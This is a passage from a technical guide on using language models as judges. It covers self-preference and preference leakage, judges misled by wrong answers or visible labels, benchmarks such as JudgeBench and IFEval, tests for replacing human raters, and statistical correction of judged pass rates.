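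This looks like strong evidence of self-preference, but a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation with a control. They took questions the judge had got wrong and replaced its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. A judge that is merely confused should be fooled about as often by either. Self-preference is the difference:

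self-preference = vote for its own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer

When Qwen2.5-72B judged math answers, its average probability of voting for a wrong answer was 54.1% if the answer was its own and 20.0 points lower if it came from another model, so over half of the apparent bias was not specific to its own answers. Only 20 questions met the conditions for this comparison. Across 37,448 comparisons modeled on four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after subtracting the control.

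The control even reversed the result for the 2023 judges. On one of the sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5 voted for its own summary with an average probability of 46.8% when that summary was the worse of the two, compared with about 69% for other models' worse summaries. GPT-4 showed the same pattern. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this result depends partly on its judgments. Self-preference remained on some tasks. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

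Roytburg and colleagues' result changes the explanation for the bias more than it reassures a developer, since a judge that fails to detect its own mistakes will also accept the same mistakes from any other model. Asking the judge for reasoning is an uncertain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models favored themselves more.

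A judge may also undervalue human writing. All three models in Panickssery and colleagues' study favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. When they scored summaries one at a time, they also tended to give human ones lower scores than those by other models, so part of this may be a general preference for machine writing. The human summaries may also have been worse, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no human ratings to compare with. A team that wants to compare a model's writing with people's should therefore have people check some of the judge's verdicts.

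### A test for self-preference

When there is no answer key, a team can compare the judge with other judges on the same responses. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models answer 3,800 medical questions and then mark all the answers as correct or incorrect. For each judge's own answers, they compared its marks with the average marks from judges in other model families. Four of the five judges marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often, by 4.4 points. Five of six comparisons between related models, such as one Gemini model judging another, also showed favoritism.

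Because both sets of marks refer to the same answers, real quality can't explain the difference. Leniency can, since a judge that marks everyone generously will also mark itself generously. The fix is to calculate the same gap for unrelated models' answers and subtract it. With invented figures, the test looks like this:

| Answers from | Judge marks correct | Outside judges mark correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
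| The judge's own model | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Unrelated models | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The judge is 5 points more lenient than the other judges in general and 10 points more lenient with its own outputs, which leaves 5 points of self-preference. A clearly positive difference is a sign of self-preference. Outside judges can share a mistaken preference, so a person should check some of their verdicts. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which also used judges from other model families as its standard, checked 283 of their decisions by hand.

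*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead looks for responses of about equal quality and tests whether the judge still favours or disfavours its own. Its automatic scoring of quality cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

Self-preference doesn't always affect a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, including the three judges themselves. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against the baseline, while the other two gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, because the differences between the models were large enough to outweigh self-preference. Mistral Large also scored GPT-3.5 generously, so part of its apparent self-preference was leniency.

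### Judging models trained on the judge's own text

A judge may also favor a candidate that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and describes three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote a candidate's training data. They can be the same model, one can derive from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In tests with several models and benchmarks, judges favored "student" models trained on data from a related model.

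The paper found this bias harder to detect than earlier ones. One reason may be that the judge and the candidate have different names and often different makers, so the comparison doesn't look like a model grading itself. The BELLE tests, in which ChatGPT scored models trained on its own text, were set up this way, as was the comparison that favored training on Ruozhiba questions.

The first check is to find out which model wrote each candidate's training data. If the judge is related to that model, the team can have an unrelated judge evaluate the same pairs. Preference leakage is likely if the candidate trained on that model's data then wins less often while the other candidates' results stay about the same.

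A team that trains its own models can run a stronger test by training two copies of one model on the same instructions, one with answers from teacher A and the other with answers from teacher B. Both teachers then compare the two students' answers. If A picks its own student in 62% of pairs and B picks A's student in 48%, the 14-point gap shows that their verdicts lean towards their own students. The gap doesn't show which student is better, because A's answers may have been better training data. To find out, the team needs human raters or a judge unrelated to either teacher.

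## Checking whether the judge can tell right answers and exact compliance

A verdict that one response is "better" can mean that people would like it more, that it is true, or that it does what the instruction asked. Agreement with raters mostly measures the first. Suppose the instruction is "In one sentence, explain what usually happens to mortgage rates when the Federal Reserve buys bonds." (The Federal Reserve is the US central bank.) Two invented responses are:

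- **Response A:** "Good question! Buying bonds raises demand for them, which pushes mortgage rates up. If you plan to buy a home, it may pay to lock in a rate early."
- **Response B:** "They usually fall."

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to please a reader who doesn't know the answer | Yes | Less so |
| True | No | Yes |
| One sentence | No (three) | Yes |

Response A's mistake comes from a conversation at the start of Zheng and colleagues' paper, in which Vicuna-13B claims that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases may raise the cost of mortgages and car loans. They normally lower it. GPT-4 called the answer "relevant and accurate" and praised its examples. GPT-4 probably picked the better answer, since the other one just repeated itself, but its explanation would have misled a developer about whether Vicuna knew the facts.

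A model's score from the judge can also rise sharply while its knowledge barely improves. In the same study, training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Alpaca-13B got 48.1% on the exam but only 4.53 from GPT-4. Answering open questions well takes more than knowledge, so the judge isn't necessarily wrong. But a team can't tell from such a score whether its model has become more accurate.

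Part of the problem is that the default prompt asked GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail in a single verdict. Asking about accuracy separately is an obvious improvement, but it only works if the judge can recognize a wrong answer.

### The math answers that fooled GPT-4

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could tell right answers from wrong ones on ten math questions. GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, which gave 20 judgments. The researchers counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

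| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default: compare the answers, explain briefly, give a verdict | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the question first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the answers with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

With the default prompt, GPT-4 already had to give an explanation before its verdict, so asking for reasons first is not enough. It did better with the second prompt because it had to work out its own solution before looking for mistakes.

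GPT-4 misjudged answers to some questions that it could solve itself. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295, and both were wrong. GPT-4 correctly calculated that the three kinds of book cost $100, $90 and $90, but it added these up to $295 and marked the second answer correct. When Zheng and colleagues asked it the question on its own, it gave the correct answer, $280.

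GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a logic question. If oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, then bananas cost the most, but both candidates called that conclusion false. GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation, even though it answered the question correctly when asked separately.

### Why a wrong answer misleads the judge

A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, and a judge's prompt contains the candidates' answers. When GPT-4 reached the end of its sum, the number 295 was already in its prompt, presented as the answer. GPT-4 most likely copied the number instead of adding.

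This also explains why telling the judge to solve the problem first only partly helps. The candidates' answers are still in the prompt while it works, and Zheng and colleagues found many cases in which GPT-4's own solution repeated exactly the mistake in the answers it was judging.

For the third prompt, GPT-4 first answered each question in a separate call that did not include the candidates' answers. GPT-4 then used this answer as the reference when judging. No person had to write a reference, and a team can reuse the same one for every candidate. But the reference may be wrong too, and the judge will then mark down candidates that answered correctly. An answer key is a better source where one exists.

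The test is small, with 20 judgments from only ten questions. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is hard to explain by chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The test also counts only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so a judge that rejected everything would have had no failures. A team repeating the test should include right answers and report both kinds of error.

The bookshop question shows another limit of pairwise comparison. The judge could choose the first answer, the second or a tie, and none of these verdicts would show the developer that both answers are wrong. It is safer to have the judge mark each response right or wrong before it compares them.

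### LLMBar and JudgeBench

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a larger test of the same ability. It contains 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. A hundred pairs came from existing collections of human preferences. The other 319 were adversarial, meaning that the researchers designed the noncompliant response to look attractive.

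One method was to take a good response to a similar but different instruction and use it as the bad option. If the instruction were to list three drawbacks of working from home, for example, the bad option might be a polished account of its benefits. A judge that rewards fluent writing on roughly the right topic will choose it.

Experts agreed with each other on 94% of the pairs, much more than raters usually agree on general preferences, because each pair had a correct choice that did not depend on taste. ChatGPT did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs. GPT-4 was the best judge but was still much less accurate than the experts. Changes to the prompt, including asking GPT-4 to first write criteria for the particular instruction and its own reference answer, improved its accuracy on the adversarial pairs by about 10 percentage points.

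Newer judges still have some of this weakness, since overlooking violations was their main fault in Wen and colleagues' 2026 test.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can recognize a correct answer, rather than whether it can tell which response followed the instructions. The researchers took questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right response with a wrong one for each. Because the same model wrote both responses, the judge could not rely on differences between models in style or length.

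| Judge | Pairs judged correctly, out of 350 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 80.9% |

The first three scores are from 2024 and the last is from 2025. GPT-4o was tested on questions that it sometimes got wrong itself, and its score is far below the 80% agreement with people that made GPT-4 popular as a judge. It would have done better on a normal mixture of easy and hard questions, but a team developing a strong model will often care most about questions near the limit of the judge's ability.

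The two best judges in the table, both from OpenAI, reason at length before answering. This helped most when the judge could work out the answer, since more reasoning may not supply a missing fact. o3-mini was right on all 42 coding pairs and 49 of the 56 math pairs, but on only 104 of the 154 knowledge pairs (68%).

Later in 2025, a reward model from Nvidia's *RLBFF* reached 81.4%, then the highest score on the public leaderboard. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026. The design is still useful, and a team can copy it with its own questions and an answer key. The team collects several responses to each question from one candidate, then pairs a right response with a wrong one.

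### When a program should do the checking

Some requirements can be checked by a short program instead of a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built from 25 kinds of these instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, using a keyword at least three times or putting the whole response in a particular format. Each of its roughly 500 prompts contains one or more of them.

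As the candidate, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts and met 83.6% of the individual constraints. The program that checks the constraints gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing and is unaffected by a friendly tone.

Whoever writes a checking program still has to use some judgment. A response might begin with the required word, but only after a line that says "Sure, here it is:". IFEval therefore reports a strict result and a looser one, for which the program also checks the response without its first or last line and without markers for bold and italic text. The looser check allows harmless additions but may also miss a real violation. A team has to decide which result matters to its users, and whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two.

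MT-Bench, which uses a judge for everything, contains several items that a program could check better. One follow-up question tells the candidate to rewrite a travel blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can test that in a few lines, and the judge can then concentrate on whether the post is any good. In another item, the candidate has to find *x* such that

4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 = 0

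If the candidate answers 2, a program can substitute the number into the equation and get 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The program doesn't need to solve the equation or understand the candidate's explanation. Similarly, running code on test inputs is a much better check than reading it. The BELLE team, which came to distrust ChatGPT's scores for math and code, could have checked many of those items this way instead of leaving them out.

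A program is the right choice when a requirement has an exact definition and the response is in a form the program can read, but it fails when many wordings are acceptable. In the German medical test by Philipp and colleagues, each question asked only for a missing word or short term. On the 3,040 questions where none of the five candidates reproduced the reference answer exactly, physicians still marked 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct. An exact-match program would have rejected all of these correct answers.

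A response can also pass a program's check and still be bad. One that repeated a single keyword 400 times would satisfy both a minimum length and a keyword requirement. A team should therefore report the program's results separately from the judge's.

### When the reference or a label steers the verdict

A reference answer protects the judge from a candidate's mistakes by giving it something else to rely on. If the reference is wrong or too narrow, it will mislead the judge instead. Philipp and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling both the physicians and the judges to treat the reference as guidance, not as a grading key. In their examples, if the reference is "vitamin K", then "phylloquinone", a chemical name for it, is also correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague.

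A label that shows a system's decision can have a similar influence. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one database has an entry for the 2001 film "The Fast and the Furious", and another has an entry with the same name for the whole film series. A judge sees both entries and the system's decision ("match" or "non-match"), and scores from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supports that decision.

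Ravideshik and Kejriwal then reversed the decision and left everything else unchanged. With their more detailed prompt, the score changed by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge, the data and the system. Claude Opus 4.7's scores changed more than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o-mini's changed least.

As the researchers point out, this does not prove that the judges were biased. If "match" is correct and deserves a 9, "non-match" is wrong and deserves a low score, so a good judge should also change its score sharply. The direction of the change is more informative, because a judge that weighs the evidence should lower its score when a correct decision becomes incorrect, whichever label it sees. In most conditions, the direction was consistent with this. The clearest sign of judges following the label came from one system's results on databases with nearly identical names,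 where 70% to 80% of scores moved in the direction of the new label when the prompt was minimal.

Hiding the decision and asking the model whether the entries matched often worked much better. One measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 with the decision visible. With it hidden, the equivalent figure for telling matches from non-matches was at least 0.98 for one of the systems. But hiding the decision also changed the task from grading to prediction, so the missing label may not explain all of the improvement. And when the two researchers scored 102 pairs by hand, the judges' scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 to 0.92, which would be surprising if the judges merely repeated the labels.

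A team should keep anything that reveals the expected verdict out of the prompt unless the judge needs it. This includes a previous judge's score, a note that a response passed review, or a candidate's own claim to have checked its work. When the task has a short answer, the judge can first answer the question without seeing the candidate's response, and a second call can compare the two answers.

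A team that gives the judge reference answers can test how much it relies on them by making a few deliberately wrong. If its verdicts follow the wrong references nearly every time, the judge is just comparing answers with the references, and every error in them will become an error in the scores. That may be acceptable for arithmetic with a reliable answer key, but it is riskier when another model wrote the references and nobody checked them.

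### Judging medical answers

In specialist fields, most people can't tell whether a response is true, so ordinary raters can't serve as the standard for testing a judge. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had people with professional knowledge decide whether responses met particular criteria. They collected more than 7,000 of these decisions, so researchers can test a judge on each criterion instead of on whether it agrees with an expert's overall impression.

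Philipp and colleagues' medical study directly compared judges with experts. Its questions came from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Ten physicians marked the candidates' answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. Nine language models then did the same under the same criteria.

All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions, and the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten (95% confidence interval 0.619 to 0.754), so it was about as good as a typical physician at this task. GPT-5.4 Mini came next at 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was the weakest at 0.327. Combining the verdicts of five judges brought no real improvement over Gemini 3 Flash alone.

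These are good results for judges running with little or no extended reasoning. But the answers were only a word or a short term, and both the judges and the physicians had a reference answer. A judge that can recognize a synonym for a drug might still miss a dangerous omission in a page of advice.

The judges were much worse at flagging uncertain answers. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, from a median of 2.7% of answers in the easiest group to 13.7% in the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on 0.51% or less of all answers, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did, even though Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of answers.

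The prompt allowed abstention only for a lack of expertise, so a judge with broad medical knowledge might reasonably abstain less than a specialist outside their own field. The two small models that abstained most were also the least accurate, and their abstention rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. Offering the judge an "I don't know" option is therefore not a reliable way to find the answers an expert should check. Disagreement between repeated runs or between different judges may be a better guide, but a team would need to test this on answers experts have already marked.

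### Judging research proposals

Unlike a medical answer, which is right or wrong even if only a physician can tell, a research proposal can't be marked right or wrong when someone has to decide whether to fund it. The best available standard is the opinion of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety proposals such researchers would prefer.

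Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, using prompts partly based on 93 real ones. Researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% without the discussion and 68% for revised scores in which they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

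Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks. A model's strength at solving problems is therefore poor evidence that it will share experts' judgment about which problems to work on. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models or firmly establish that even Fable 5 was better than chance.

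The human figure of 77% is also uncertain. To estimate it, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores in a comparison could come from different people. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals. Both figures are high partly because the researchers had removed the pairs that people found difficult, so they do not show how often experts agree on ordinary proposals.

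Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when proposals addressed the same question, models put too much weight on how directly they answered it. Experts may care more about whether the work would succeed or matter, which is harder to judge from the text.

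One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. The models also had nothing like the discussion that made the human scores more consistent. The gap between 60% and 77% might shrink if the judge could look up earlier work or exchange arguments with another model, but human agreement might also rise if people had more time.

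## Deciding whether the judge may replace human raters, and correcting its scores

A team that has measured its judge's agreement with people and tested it for bias still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace human raters. No fixed agreement rate can settle this, but a statistical test from 2025 gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing the judge with the raters. A judge can pass this test and still give a candidate the wrong score, so the team may also have to correct the scores it reports.

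### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat the judge as a possible stand-in for one member of a panel of raters. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three raters and the judge label the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one rater. On every item, the researcher checks how closely the judge matches the remaining raters and how closely the missing rater matches them. For verdicts such as "A is better", this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.
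3. The researcher counts the items on which the judge matched at least as well as the missing rater, and the items on which the rater matched at least as well as the judge. If they did equally well, the item counts for both.
4. The researcher subtracts a margin from the rater's share, because a judge costs much less than a person. The judge beats this rater if its own share is higher than the reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
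5. The researcher repeats this for every rater and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose Ann and Ben prefer response A, Carla calls a tie, and the judge picks A. If we leave Carla out, the judge matches both remaining raters and Carla matches neither, so the judge does better on this item. If we leave Ann out, she and the judge each match Ben but not Carla, so the item counts in favor of both.

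Suppose that over 100 items the judge does at least as well as Carla on 75, and Carla does at least as well as the judge on 80. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the judge has to score significantly above 65%. Its 75% is 10 points higher, but the standard error is nearly 7 points, so the judge narrowly fails the test against Carla (p = 0.07). With 200 items and the same percentages, p would be about 0.02. A judge can fail because the sample was too small, so failing doesn't prove that it is worse than a person.

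Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 20 points for expert raters, 15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 10 for crowd workers. With a 20-point margin, most judges that passed needed fewer than 100 items; with a 10-point margin, they typically needed 100 to 150.

The size of the margin often decides the outcome. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every data set when the margin exceeded 30 points, and almost none passed when it was below 5. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, not necessarily as good as a person. A team should choose the margin before it sees the results and explain the choice.

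### Results on ten data sets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the six could not process images, so only four took part in the image tasks. These are the results with a plain prompt:

| Data set | Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Choose the better chatbot conversation | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Score summaries written by models | Experts | 0 of 6 |
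| LGBTeen | Assess chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Score the quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Name the relationship between two words | Crowd | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Identify sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowd | 5 of 6 |
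| CEBaB-S | Predict a review's star rating | Crowd | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | Crowd | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 cases. But only the first three data sets involve judging models' responses or summaries, and on those the models passed in 2 of 18 cases, even with the generous margin for experts. A model's success at sorting restaurant reviews is therefore weak evidence that it can judge chatbots.

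On MT-Bench, the source of the well-known 80% figure for GPT-4, GPT-4o was the best judge. It matched the majority verdict on 68% of items but did not beat any expert by the required amount. The sample was small, with about 82 items per expert and usually only two experts per item, so leaving one out usually left only one to compare with.

Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped in several cases. With them, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval, using samples of 100 items. No model passed on MT-Bench with any prompting method.

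SummEval also shows how a poor judge can pass the test. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the article, so a judge that always gave the top score would have matched most of their scores. A small model, Mistral 7B, also gave mostly top scores and passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole data set correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and giving rare scores more weight when one score dominates.

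### A test that needs no fixed panel

The original test requires the same raters to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. For example, each visitor to a site like Chatbot Arena may vote only once or twice. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe a version called AltRA-Test that requires at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave them.

The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, in which some may appear more than once, and picks three human labels for each. It measures agreement among the three sets of labels using Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the judge's and measures agreement again. If the judge's labels reflect what the raters have in common, agreement should stay about the same or rise.

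By default, the judge may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04. The judge passes if the drop in alpha stays within this limit in at least 95% of the random samples.

Omar and colleagues tried the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters, and with 200 items it passed 98%. It passed fewer than 5% of the judges that were less accurate than the raters. It also correctly passed more judges than the older test did at the same rate of wrong passes.

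The researchers then tried 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed for 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one prompt. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. The task mattered more than the model or prompt, since every model passed for restaurant reviews and none did for judging persuasiveness.

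One image data set had an answer key, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the right models had passed. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average rater, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. A simulated judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices fell below this level, so the recommendation rules out many comparisons of AI output.

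### Errors that both tests miss

Both tests use the raters as the standard, so neither can detect mistakes that the judge and the raters share. If most raters wrongly believe that mortgage rates rise when a central bank buys bonds, they may prefer a confident answer that makes this mistake. A judge that prefers the correct answer will then score lower than one that agrees with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge does best on their test by always giving the majority's verdict, even when the majority is wrong. To check accuracy, a team also needs an answer key or a specialist.

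A model can also pass these tests while disagreeing with a minority of raters. Omar and colleagues used a data set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, which recorded the raters' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

A bias towards one candidate can go undetected in the same way. If a team tests its judge on responses from ten candidates and the judge overrates one of them, only a tenth of the items are affected. The judge may therefore easily pass the test and still give that candidate too high a score.

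### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that marks responses as good or bad can fail a good response or pass a bad one. Here, a response is "good" if people would pass it. *Sensitivity* is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad responses that it fails. A team can estimate both rates from a *calibration sample*, a set of responses that both people and the judge have marked.

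The judge's passes consist of good responses that it recognized and bad ones that it let through:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

judged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

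Suppose the judge passes 70% of a candidate's responses, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Then

true rate = (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

Counting responses confirms this. If 667 of 1,000 responses are good, the judge passes 600 of the good ones and 100 of the 333 bad ones, for a total of 700.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, took this formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They point out that the direction of the error depends on the candidate's true rate. This judge overrates candidates whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. It would give a candidate with no good responses a score of 30% and a perfect candidate 90%.

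Some judges make one kind of error far more often than the other. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models as a group accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would give two candidates with true pass rates of 50% and 80% scores of about 86% and 92%, reducing a 30-point difference to about 6 points.

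The formula also works for win rates if ties are left out. Sensitivity is then how often the judge picks the candidate when people prefer the candidate, and specificity is how often it picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent. If the two rates add up to about 1, the judge is no better than guessing and no formula can correct its scores.

A judge used to find rare failures can raise mostly false alarms even if it seldom errs. If one message in 10,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, about 99% of its flags will be wrong. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers. Only 0.6% of its judges' flags were real failures. The company raised this to 49% by requiring several runs of a judge to agree, choosing the best model for each check and softening the criteria. The judges still caught every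 case in a set of extreme failures, but those cases were synthetic, so the result is weaker evidence about subtle failures in real classrooms.

### Including the calibration sample's own error

A corrected score is only as reliable as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity behind it. If *n* is the number of responses the judge scored, *g* the number of good responses in the calibration sample and *b* the number of bad ones, the standard error is approximately

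√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*b* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*g* ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here *p* is the judged rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The first term under the root is the uncertainty from the judged responses, and the other two are the uncertainty from the calibration sample.

In the example above, suppose the judge scored 1,000 responses and the calibration sample had 100 good and 100 bad ones. The corrected rate then has a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.76. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which barely change the result here. A team that ignored the judge's errors would have reported 0.70, with a much too narrow interval from 0.67 to 0.73. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, such intervals almost never contained the true rate.

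Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of responses, the margin of error would only fall from 9.5 percentage points to 8.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample.

It may even be better to ignore the judge and use the 200 human verdicts directly. If people mark 200 randomly chosen responses from the candidate, the margin of error from their verdicts alone is 6.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be more than about 85% accurate to be worth using, even in the most favorable case, when half of the responses are good. If 80% are good, the threshold is about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the easier AlpacaEval data, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

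A different method combines human and judge verdicts without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It is called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, and it starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

true rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judged rate on all other responses − judged rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 66% of 200 responses. The judge passes 68% of the same 200 but 70% of the other 1,000, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than average. With λ at 0.53, the estimate is 0.66 + 0.53 × 0.02 ≈ 0.67. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a λ near zero and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate.

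The following margins come from applying each method to the same example.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate, 1,000 responses | 70% (biased) | ±2.8 points |
| 200 human verdicts alone | 67% | ±6.5 points |
| Judge with the correction formula | 67% | ±9.5 points |
| Judge and people combined with PPI++ | 67% | ±5.4 points |

PPI++ is the most precise unbiased method here, but it needs new human verdicts for every candidate. The correction formula lets a team reuse the calibration sample, even for a candidate with a very different share of good responses, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

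Lee and colleagues also tested the formula on human votes for six Chatbot Arena models. They calibrated GPT-4.1-mini on a random 10% of the votes and estimated each model's win rate on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

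When human verdicts are very scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the candidate's failure rate together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human verdicts make plausible. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates more stable. Because the judge's accuracy may also vary with its confidence, the researchers tried estimating its errors separately at different confidence levels. That reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human verdicts were few.

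### Why two candidates may need separate corrections

Reusing one calibration sample is risky when the judge treats candidates differently. Suppose candidate A is better than candidate B, but the judge is strict with A and lenient with B:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
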